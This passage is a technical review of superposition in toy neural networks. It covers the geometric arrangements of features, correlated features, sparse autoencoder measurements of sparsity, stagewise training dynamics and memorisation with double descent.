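These differences in where the boundaries fall come partly from the activation function and partly from what each network has to do with its features. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their own model with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Its diagram kept the same general shape with both, with abrupt changes for dense features and a smooth region of sharing for sparse ones. Their model adds up its neurons' outputs before computing the error, while the ReLU output model has to get every feature right separately.

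## The geometric arrangements of equal features

If all features are equally important and equally rare, none is more useful to represent than any other. To study how many features a network stores in this case and how it arranges them, Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU output models with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity.

### Plateaus in the number of dimensions per feature

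To count the stored features, they added up the squares of all the entries of W. This sum, written ‖W‖²_F, is also the total of the squared lengths of the feature directions. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1 and a dropped feature one of length about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. The number of dimensions per stored feature is then

m / ‖W‖²_F

The exact values of n and m hardly matter as long as n is much larger than m. Doubling m doubles the number of features the network stores.

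This ratio falls unevenly as features become rarer, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. On the plateau at 1/2, the network stores about 60 features as antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity. The limits found for smaller networks help explain why this plateau is so wide. For two equal features, sharing a dimension is better than dropping one at any p below about 0.57. At most 2m features can avoid positive overlap altogether, so a 61st feature would cause errors even when only one feature is active.

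Elhage and colleagues found more structure when they plotted each feature's capacity (the fraction of a dimension it occupies) instead of the average. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. There was no cluster at 1, although the average has a plateau there. With dense, equal features, any 30 perpendicular mixtures of features work as well as 30 of the features themselves, so training does not push individual features to line up with a dimension.

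### The capacity of each shape

Each fraction above 0 corresponds to a shape whose corners are the tips of the feature directions. If the directions have length 1, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its squared inner products with all the features in the shape, including itself.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Inner products with the other features | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
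| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 (twice) | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 (three times) | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 1/3 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −1/3, −0.80 (twice) | 3/8 |

For the tetrahedron, the sum is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3, so the capacity is 3/4.

A square antiprism is a cube whose top face has been twisted by 45 degrees. If its two squares are at heights of 0.58 and −0.58, with each corner at a squared height of 1/3 and a squared distance of 2/3 from the vertical axis, then two corners of the same square have an inner product of 1/3 if they are neighbours and −1/3 if they are opposite. For two corners from different squares, the inner product is either 0.47 − 0.33 = 0.14 or −0.47 − 0.33 = −0.80. The squared inner products of one corner with all eight corners, including itself, add up to 1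 + 3/9 + 2 × 0.019 + 2 × 0.648 = 2.67, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.67 = 3/8.

All five shapes are tight frames, meaning that their vectors cover every direction of their space equally. For q vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, each vector's squared inner products with all q vectors therefore sum to q/d, so each capacity is the fraction d/q.

### Spreading points on a sphere

The Thomson problem, named after the physicist J. J. Thomson, asks how to place mutually repelling charges on a sphere so that their total energy is as low as possible. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the toy network faces a similar problem. Suppose that a fixed number of features have directions of length 1, the rest have length 0, and the biases are zero. On inputs with one active feature, the only part of the loss that depends on the arrangement is then proportional to

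Σᵢ≠ⱼ max(0, wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Each stored feature is a point on a sphere in m-dimensional space, and the sum is the energy. Unlike electric charges, two features stop repelling each other once their directions are at least 90 degrees apart.

The square antiprism is the most informative match. It is much less familiar than the cube, and is known mainly as the solution to the Thomson problem for eight charges. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cube's corners also have a capacity of 3/8, so the network's preference for the antiprism must be explained by energy rather than capacity. Each corner of a cube has an inner product of 1/3 with three others, so its positive overlaps contribute 3 × 1/9 = 0.33. In the antiprism above, they contribute 2 × 1/9 + 2 × 0.019 = 0.26.

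However, the analogy does not explain why features form triangles and tetrahedra. Neither shape has any positive overlap, so both have zero energy, but so do many other arrangements. For example, two of three features in a plane could be antipodal, with the third at right angles to both. To choose between these arrangements, one has to look at inputs where several features are active.

### Matrices as shapes

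The output of the ReLU output model depends on the weight matrix W only through WᵀW, the table of inner products between feature directions. This table fixes the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so it determines a set of n points up to rotation and reflection. Conversely, any set of n points in m dimensions gives such a table. Every strategy for superposition therefore corresponds to a polytope, the generalization of polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions.

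A shape can also be built from the direction that W discards. Projecting three perpendicular unit vectors, one per feature, onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) gives three arrows of squared length 2/3. Any two of them have an inner product of −1/3, so they are 120 degrees apart and form the triangle. Discarding (1, 1, 0) instead gives an antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension. With n features, discarding (1, 1, …, 1) gives a simplex, the general form of the triangle and the tetrahedron.

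As the earlier comparison showed, for three equal, rare features and no biases, giving up the direction (1, 1, 0), which produces a pair plus a dedicated dimension, leads to a slightly lower loss than giving up (1, 1, 1), which produces the triangle. Elhage and colleagues thought (1, 1, …, 1) was the best direction to give up when features are equal and sparse, because it represents the input in which every feature is active at once. Training can still settle on the triangle, because small changes to its angles raise the loss.

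### Blocks at right angles

Many solutions to the Thomson problem are not uniform polytopes, in which every corner has the same surroundings. Five charges, for example, form a triangular bipyramid, with three around the equator and one at each pole. If five features shared three dimensions evenly, each would have a capacity of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues found features at 2/3 alongside features at 1/2, but no cluster at 3/5.

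A triangular bipyramid combines a triangle in one plane with an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. Geometers call this combination a tegum product. The triangle's corners are perpendicular to the poles, so each of the three corners has a capacity of 2/3, as in a separate triangle, and each of the two poles has 1/2, as in a separate pair. The total is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid has five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, and an octahedron is three antipodal pairs. Such products may also explain why shapes from ordinary space appear in a 30-dimensional layer, because the network can fill the 30 dimensions with perpendicular blocks of one, two or three dimensions each.

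Splitting features into blocks limits how many can interfere with one another. Suppose 60 stored features are each active with probability 0.05. If all 60 overlapped, at least one other active feature would interfere with an active feature 95% of the time. In a pentagon, where each feature overlaps with only four others, that falls to about 19%, and in an antipodal pair to 5%.

The loss of a network made of perpendicular blocks is the sum of the losses of its blocks. The analysis of inputs with one active feature therefore applies to large networks, even though several features are nearly always active in them. It needs only one active feature per block, which remains the most common case after an empty block.

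### Stretching the pentagon

Real features are not equal. In the experiment where one of the pentagon's five features became rarer, the pentagon first changed shape and then collapsed into two antipodal pairs.

When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon more common than the others, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others closed in on it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, with a probability of being active near 0.02 instead of 0.05, the pentagon collapsed and the model dropped the feature. Dropping a feature adds less to the loss the rarer it is, whereas in the pentagon the four common features interfere with their neighbours however rare the fifth one is.

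Networks with two dimensions were much harder to train than networks with three, so the researchers trained each one several times and kept the best result. They concluded that unequal features at least sometimes stretch the shapes that equal features form, until the network jumps to another shape. Varying a feature's importance had a similar effect.

### How general the shapes are

Elhage and colleagues wrote that this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to their model. Sachan's group reproduced the plot for equal features, and Wu and Mossing obtained similar plots, but both groups used the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues.

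Even in this model, the shapes are not always tidy. In a note published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, co-authors Tom Henighan and Chris Olah described a brief investigation of this. They found that the structure is often cleaner when more features compete for the same dimensions, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seemed to help.

A different loss can remove the small shapes. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. Within a single block, capacity can be divided in any proportion, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. With many small blocks, the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale each block separately. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this freedom over lengths helps the ReLU model but not the quadratic model.

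When features are equal, the quadratic loss depends on the angles only through the total squared overlap, which is the same for every tight frame of equally long vectors. An octahedron is therefore no better than an irregular tight frame of six vectors in three dimensions. The ReLU makes the loss differ between these arrangements because it removes negative overlaps and keeps positive ones. Block size matters for interpretability because one can choose axes that each mix only a few features if the blocks are small, while every axis in a large block mixes many.

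Ivanov and colleagues looked for a more general account based on the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, called the frame operator. Renumbering the features reorders the rows and columns of WᵀW but leaves F unchanged, and the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The researchers' example is the triangular bipyramid, with rock, paper and scissors as the triangle and heads and tails as the pair. F multiplies every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector along the pair's axis by 2. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the capacities of each feature in the triangle and the pair, respectively.

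Their main theorem says that if the capacities add up to exactly m, every feature direction is an eigenvector of F. The proof starts by writing capacity as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the capacity of feature i is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, and these upper limits add up to m. If the capacities also add up to m, each one must equal its limit, which happens only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features at the limit split into perpendicular tight frames, a result that Scherlis and colleagues reached in a different way.

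Ivanov and colleagues also tested whether trained networks reach the limit by training 3,200 ReLU output models with 1,024 equal features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 99%. The capacities added up to about m throughout, with a slight shortfall at high sparsity, where a few features were spread over several eigenspaces.

A small shortfall leaves most of the structure intact. If the total is 99% of m, for example, features at least 10% below their individual limits can account for at most a tenth of the dimensions. An ordered arrangement can also fall short. With no biases, the square antiprism with the least positive interference is slightly flatter than the one described above, and its capacities add up to 2.99 instead of 3.

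The theorem does not explain why training produces particular shapes. Thirty antipodal pairs all have the eigenvalue 2, so F is the same for them as for an irregular tight frame of 60 unit vectors in 30 dimensions. Reversing a vector also leaves F unchanged, so F is the same for an antipodal pair as for two features stored along the same direction, although the ReLU's outputs are very different in the two cases. To identify a shape, Ivanov and colleagues have to compare the eigenspaces of WᵀW with those of known symmetric patterns. They have confirmed that the capacities add up to m only in toy models, so it is still unknown whether a language model's features form blocks like these.

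## Correlated features and the statistics of natural data

The toy models described so far used features that occur independently of one another, but features in natural data are correlated. A picture with fur probably also has ears, and a text in French is rarely also in Korean. Elhage and colleagues trained further toy models to see how these correlations change the arrangement of features.

### Features that occur together, and features that never do

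In the correlated sets, one random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero. The active features take independent values between 0 and 1. In the anticorrelated sets, all the features are zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise exactly one feature, picked at random, is active.

In networks with two hidden dimensions, the arrangement of correlated features depended roughly on how much room there was. If there is enough room, correlated features are at right angles. If there is less, they lie side by side, so that they interfere positively instead of negatively. If there is less still, they merge, so for two features a and b the network stores only their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tend to overlap, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

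Two features that have to fit into one dimension show why. If there are no biases and the pair is active with probability p, the average losses are:

| Arrangement | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | p/3 | 0 |
| Merged into one direction | p/12 | p/6 |
| One feature dropped | p/3 | p/6 |

If two features always occur together, representing them in opposite directions is no better than dropping one of them, because they partly cancel every time. Merging them, as in McGrath's "confused feature" solution, gives a much lower loss. Features that never occur together can't cancel, so they can be represented in opposite directions without increasing the loss, however common they are.

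Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features in three correlated pairs to see how features go from being represented side by side to being merged. When the features were rare, they formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually collapsed into its principal component. When they were most frequent, the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), as in a linear network.

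Suppose the features are arranged in a regular hexagon, with squared arrow lengths of 2/3 and no biases. If one pair is active with values a and b, the network outputs 2a/3 + b/3 and a/3 + 2b/3, and one feature outside the pair wrongly gets an output of |a − b|/3. The total squared error averages 1/18, compared with 1/12 for merged pairs placed 120 degrees apart. But when two pairs are active and all four values are 1, the hexagon outputs 1 for two of those features and 0 for the other two, an error of 2. The merged pairs output 0.5 for all four, an error of 1. Merging therefore becomes a better choice as different pairs are active together more often.

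In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. Elhage and colleagues called this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks had such bases, researchers could restrict the data to one kind of input, such as pictures of animals, and use PCA on it as if there were no superposition.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINOv2, gives some reason for doubt. It used a sparse autoencoder to estimate the model's feature directions, and found that the features most useful for any one task overlapped more than usual. Those for finding the outlines of objects, for example, formed a tight cluster. (Features that serve the same task need not be active on the same part of an image, so this is not a direct test.)

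### How overlap can help

Interference between independent features is noise, but Prieto and colleagues showed that interference between correlated features can supply part of the signal. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value x and share one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. The reading for feature 1 is then 0.5x from its own signal plus 0.5x from feature 2, which adds up to x.

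The general argument starts from a linear network. Measure each feature from its average, so that the bias drops out. The output for feature i is then

x′ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is the interference from all the other features. The best linear network projects the data onto their top m principal components. If the n features only vary in m independent ways, this projection loses nothing, so x′ᵢ = xᵢ and

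Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The interference is therefore proportional to the feature's own value and makes up exactly for the shortfall in its signal. Natural data never fit perfectly into m components, and the leftover variance causes errors that a ReLU and a negative bias can partly remove.

A network with a ReLU could also keep its features as separate as possible and filter out the interference. Which solution it learns depends partly on weight decay, a common loss term that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Filtering needs directions of length about 1, so its sum of squared weights is roughly the number of stored features, while the projection's is only m. Weight decay therefore favours the projection, especially when m is much smaller than n.

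How a network arranges correlated features also depends on its width. Prieto and colleagues generated 12 features with circular correlations, like those of months, where each feature occurs most often with its neighbours. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, much as a linear network did. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it used antipodal pairs, which is possible because six dimensions can hold six pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

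### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

Testing the idea on natural data requires realistic correlations and features known in advance. Prieto and colleagues built a dataset with both, called Bag-of-Words Superposition, from the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words after excluding prepositions and other very common words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears in them and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained ReLU output models of various widths on about 1.6 million such inputs.

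At m = 200, words with related meanings had similar directions. There were clusters for verbs, names and sports, and the science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at m = 800, but weight decay restored them. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with R² below 0.3, were clustered with related words, so a word's position reflects which other words it occurs with and doesn't prove that the network can recover the word itself.

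In the text, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and PCA on the month columns of the data already arranges the months in a circle. Their directions in a trained network with m = 1,000 also formed a circle. The direction for "Christmas" pointed roughly the same way as the one for "December", so the presence of "December" increased the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to that reading nearly cancelled.

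The word "Beatles" shows the two mechanisms working together. When it was the only active word, the network barely reconstructed it. On real text, its R² was above 0.5, and the other words improved the reconstruction on 81% of the validation inputs that contained it. When those other words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" near zero.

These results correct the part of the 2022 account that describes interference as noise that a good arrangement minimises and a ReLU removes. They also explain why related features cluster in language models, which small regular shapes can't explain. But filtering out interference is still important. In a network with m = 800 and a recovery threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

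Elhage and colleagues had already seen correlated features lie side by side and described a tradeoff between PCA and superposition. But the three pairs of correlated features in their experiment were independent of one another, so every principal component carried a lot of variance. Compressing the data further made the two features in a pair indistinguishable. Text has many overlapping correlations, which allow thousands of words to share a few hundred components and still have different directions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

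It is less clear how much of the geometry in large models comes from correlations. In DINOv2, the correlation between how often two features were active together and how similar their directions were was only 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation. Circles can also have other causes. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with no correlations between the numbers, and it still arranged them in circles because it used their sines and cosines to compute the answer. (Some features in language models may likewise need more than one dimension.)

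### Rare features and crowded inputs

Superposition needs sparse features, but "sparse" can mean either that each feature has a small probability p of being active or that the number k of features active at once is small. With n features, k averages pn, so many features can be active at once even if each one is rare.

When features are correlated, the average number active at once can be a misleading guide to how often many are active together. Suppose 1,000 features are each active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, an average of 10 are active at once, and 20 or more are active on only 0.3% of inputs. If they come in 100 independent groups of ten, with all the features in a group active together, the average is still 10, but 20 or more are active on 26% of inputs.

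In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The autoencoders worked best with about 200 features active per token (a word or part of a word). This suggests that features in language models are rarely active, on about 0.6% of tokens on average.

Whether 200 active features is a small number depends on the decoder. Gemma-2-2b's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. With random directions and equally strong features, the noise in a simple linear readout would be √(200/2,304), or about 0.29, and roughly 1,500 inactive features would have readouts above 0.5. A decoder that estimates all the features jointly might still succeed, because k ln(n/k), for k active features out of n, is only about 1,000, below the 2,304 dimensions available. Unequal strengths and learned directions would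 change both figures, but natural features don't appear to be so sparse that the choice of decoder doesn't matter.

Most dictionary features in vision models are also rarely active, as *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found for several kinds of token. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) found 589,824 features across the 12 layers of the image model CLIP using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. About 95% of these features were inactive on any given image. However, the method allowed up to 1,024 active features at each position, more than the 768 independent directions needed to write any 768-dimensional output exactly. So although each feature is rarely active, the number active at once is not small.

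### Features that are active much of the time

Some dictionary features are often active. In DINOv2, three were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied sparse autoencoder features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether the autoencoder had created these dense features, they removed the subspace the features span from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. The density therefore comes from something in the model's activations.

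Many dense features are interpretable. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting the next word. Others affect how confident the model's predictions are. In a layer near the end of the model, 21 dense features each raised or lowered the chances of tokens starting with a particular letter. These were about a fifth of the layer's dense features, so it had roughly 100 in total. Since each dense feature is active on at least a tenth of tokens, together they add roughly 10 or more active features to the average token.

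Dense features also tend to come in opposite pairs. A sparse autoencoder's feature values can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. This explanation is simpler than attributing the pairs to anticorrelation, which produces a similar arrangement in the toy models. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

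### The circularity in measuring sparsity

All these frequencies come from methods that push features to be sparse. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a sparse decomposition because of a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse, which the known examples in language models seemed to fit. The sparsity of the features they found therefore can't confirm the hypothesis. In autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, the average frequency is k divided by the size of the dictionary, and the researcher chooses both.

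Training an autoencoder favors the wrong features when k, the number of active features allowed, is too low, so good reconstruction doesn't show that k is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 known orthogonal features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active features mixed correlated features together and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that used the true directions under the same limit. The mixing also adds negative amounts of anticorrelated features, so a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. Many public dictionaries for large models have fewer than 100 active features per token, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

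Another problem is that an autoencoder can split one signal into many features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten language models, a few enormous activations made a single direction account for 70–99.9% of the variance. The autoencoders rebuilt this direction from 38 to 106 partly aligned features, and the set changed between training runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. But across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features recurred, with or without the correction. If a feature appears in only one run, its frequency is weak evidence about the model.

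Conversely, a dictionary may show one feature where the model has two if those two always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

Two studies partly avoid this circularity. In the retraining experiment of Sun and colleagues, dense features appeared despite the pressure towards sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the k at which the learned directions overlap least on average, which recovered the true value of 11 in their toy data. In the two language models, overlap rose sharply once k fell below about 200, and the features were also most useful for detecting known properties at around that value. But the method treats overlap as a sign that the autoencoder has mixed features together. If language models store correlated features along similar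 directions, as the word networks did, some of that overlap comes from the model rather than the autoencoder.

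## How superposition forms during training, and what happens with few examples

How a network arranges its features also depends on the course of training and on how many examples it sees. In the toy models, features switch abruptly between arrangements during training. The arrangement also changes abruptly with the number of examples, and a network with too few puts the examples themselves in superposition instead of their features.

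### Jumps and stages

Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's capacity while training a network with many equal features. In the run they describe, all the features ended up in antipodal pairs. Before that, some features jumped between capacities and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. This is a guess from small networks, but it fits the way features split into blocks at right angles, because one block can change shape without disturbing the others.

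They also trained a network with six features in three dimensions. The features came in two sets of three, and all the features in a set were active together. The loss fell in distinct stages, each corresponding to a simple geometric change. The network first found the same linear solution as principal component analysis. This may be because, when the sets are rarely active, the sum of the three features in a set has about ten times the variance of any difference between them. A network that learns high-variance directions first will therefore start by giving all three features nearly the same direction, and separate them later.

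The final arrangement was an octahedron in which each antipodal pair had one feature from each set. As in the larger network with two correlated sets, features that are active together ended up at right angles. The runs differed mostly in the middle of training, when some networks went directly to an antiprism (two triangles, one twisted against the other) and others formed antipodal pairs first.

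### Polygons as resting places

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, explained the plateaus between such drops for networks with two dimensions. Their inputs have exactly one active feature, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes it possible to solve the integrals for one active feature that appeared earlier. For example, suppose that wᵢ·wⱼ = g is positive and the bias b of output i lies between −g and 0. When feature j is active, its interference adds an average squared error to output i of

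(g + b)³ / 3g

The whole loss is a sum of terms like this one, so its slope can be calculated exactly.

A critical point is a setting of the weights and biases at which the slope is zero in every direction. Gradient descent follows the slope, so it slows down near critical points and the loss levels off. Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, with any leftover features dropped. They studied six features in most detail. A square drops two of these features and has a loss of 0.111, while three better solutions are:

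| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, outputting 0 for the sixth feature | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon, outputting the sixth feature's average | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The local learning coefficient, λ, in the last column comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same outputs. It measures a solution's complexity by how precisely its parameters must be set. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss.

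A network with six features and two dimensions has 12 weights and 6 biases, or 18 parameters. When the features form a hexagon, rotating it doesn't change the loss, but moving in any of the other 17 directions raises it, so λ is half of 17, or 8.5. In the first pentagon, the sixth feature has a negative bias and a vector of length zero. Small changes to that bias and to the vector's two coordinates don't affect any output. This leaves 14 directions that raise the loss, so λ is 7. If the sixth output has a positive bias instead, even a slight overlap with another feature changes that output, and λ is 8.5 again.

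### More data and more training

This measure of complexity matters in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters instead of training one network. These probabilities, called the posterior, depend on how well each setting fits the data and on a prior chosen in advance. For T training examples, the posterior concentrates around the solution with the lowest value of

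T·L + λ log T + constant

where L is the solution's loss. With little data, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss, because many nearby settings work equally well. As T grows, the first term grows faster than the second, and the posterior eventually moves to a more complex solution with a lower loss.

For six features, the formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and found the switch between 600 and 700. Below about 400 examples, many samples were hard to assign to a polygon, so the test provides little evidence about smaller datasets.

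They then trained networks on a fixed set of 1,000 examples by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. They started some runs near a square, so that the networks would pass through high-loss solutions, and others from samples of the posterior at T = 100. The loss levelled off at values that matched the known critical points, and each time it dropped, the estimated λ rose. A common route was from a square to the first pentagon and then to the second.

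The same polygons appear in the posterior and in gradient descent, and both move from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. But their transitions do not match one for one. The switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the posterior, never occurred during gradient descent. Chen and colleagues explain that the posterior can shift between distant regions, while gradient descent has to cross the space between them and may meet a barrier. They therefore proposed only that every transition during training has a corresponding transition in the posterior, which they called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they saw and were inconclusive for two.

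The hypothesis is hard to test partly because the posterior depends on the prior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the hypothesis to networks that learn from rewards, notes that a different prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used the local learning coefficient to divide transformer training into stages and found similar stages in independent runs. It leaves open how Bayesian transitions relate to training in general.

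Staged learning can be explained without the Bayesian account. Researchers have long known that linear networks learn principal components by passing near a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this explanation to a broad class of networks, including ones with attention. They call a solution simple if a network with few hidden units could express it. Ivanov and colleagues add that training can end in regular geometric arrangements partly because tight frames that use all the available capacity are stable under gradient descent.

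### How fast the loss falls

In large models, the training loss often falls smoothly as a power of time, t^(−α), with no visible stages. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how superposition affects the exponent α, using networks with 1,024 features. Feature i is active with probability proportional to i^(−a), and on average one feature is active at a time. The network has to output each feature's value multiplied by i^(−c), so later features are rarer and less important.

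Without superposition, every feature has its own dimension and the network learns one multiplier per feature. Each multiplier approaches its target at a rate proportional to how often its feature is active. By time t, the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) features, and almost all the remaining loss comes from the rest. Feature i contributes i^(−a−2c) to that loss, because squaring the error squares the multiplier. Adding up the contributions of the unlearned features gives

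α = (a + 2c − 1) / a

For a = 1.1 and c = 0, α is only 0.09, so doubling the training time lowers the loss by about 6%. The measured exponents matched the formula.

To add superposition, the researchers compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions along fixed random directions. The network learned a square matrix acting on the compressed vector and a bias for each output, followed by a ReLU. In the middle of training, α was now close to 1 whatever the values of a and c. Each entry of the learned matrix affected many features, so their errors now fell together instead of one after another. When the network could also learn the directions, α was 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for 128, 256 and 512 dimensions.

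The exponent of 1 was measured. Shi and colleagues describe the power law under superposition as derived, but their derivation covers only the networks without superposition. A linear version of the model explains why compressed features learn at similar rates, but not why α is 1, which required the ReLU and the bias. The networks without superposition had no ReLU or bias, so the comparison between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of superposition.

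The speed-up also has limits. The narrow networks' loss eventually stops falling because they can't reproduce every feature, while the full-width network's loss keeps falling towards zero. Without superposition, the formula gives α = 1 if c = 0.5, and more than 1 if c is higher. The experiments stopped at c = 0.5, so they covered only cases in which an exponent of 1 is at least as fast as learning without superposition. They also started with the features already in superposition, so they tested how it affects learning speed, not how it forms.

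### Storing examples instead of features

All of these experiments except those of Chen, Lau and colleagues drew fresh inputs throughout training. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the ReLU output model on fixed datasets of different sizes to study how networks memorise. A language model that can recite text would waste many neurons if it used one for each passage. Only one passage occurs at a time, so memorised passages are well suited to superposition.

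Their networks had n = 10,000 equally important features and, in the main experiment, m = 2 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability p = 0.001, so a typical example had ten active features. The researchers rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorising easier. They trained the networks for 50,000 steps with mild weight decay, using the whole dataset at each step.

With small datasets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples, h = Wx, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Applying the capacity formula to these vectors instead of the feature directions gave each of the T examples a capacity of 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions, so the network represented each example as a single feature.

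This works because sparse examples rarely have anything in common. Two of them share an average of only 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 active features, so they are nearly always at right angles. The network can then store any number of them in two dimensions, given enough numerical precision. Each active feature identifies one example, and its bias can cancel the interference from neighbouring corners. In the pentagon of features, such a bias also damaged weak values. Here every example has the same length, so longer hidden vectors can restore the loss exactly. The required length r satisfies

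r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1

which gives about 7 for 30 examples and 23 for 100. Weight decay makes vectors this long costly. In the trained networks, the lengths peaked at around 30 examples.

With large datasets, the networks learned features. The vectors for five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the networks largely ignored the rest. Most examples contained at most one of the five, so the examples' hidden vectors also traced out a pentagon.

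### Why more data can make things worse

Between these two regimes, the loss on new inputs rose before it fell, an example of double descent. The term usually refers to test loss that falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back about three decades before its recent popularity and shows that linear models have it too. A linear model with exactly as many parameters as examples has only one way to fit them all, and that fit may require extreme weights. A larger model can fit them in many ways. Double descent is more surprising when the dataset grows instead, because more data should reduce overfitting.

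In the toy model, the peak in test loss may arise from how often each feature occurs in the training data. Always outputting zero gives a loss of 1, since every input has length 1. With ten training examples, a new input shares on average only 0.1 active features with the whole training set. A network that has memorised the examples therefore outputs almost zero, and its test loss is close to 1. With 1,000 examples, each feature occurs in about one of them. A new input's ten active features then make the network output parts of roughly ten different examples. These parts are mostly wrong, so the network can do worse than if it output zero. With far more data, each feature occurs in many different combinations, and the network can learn it separately.

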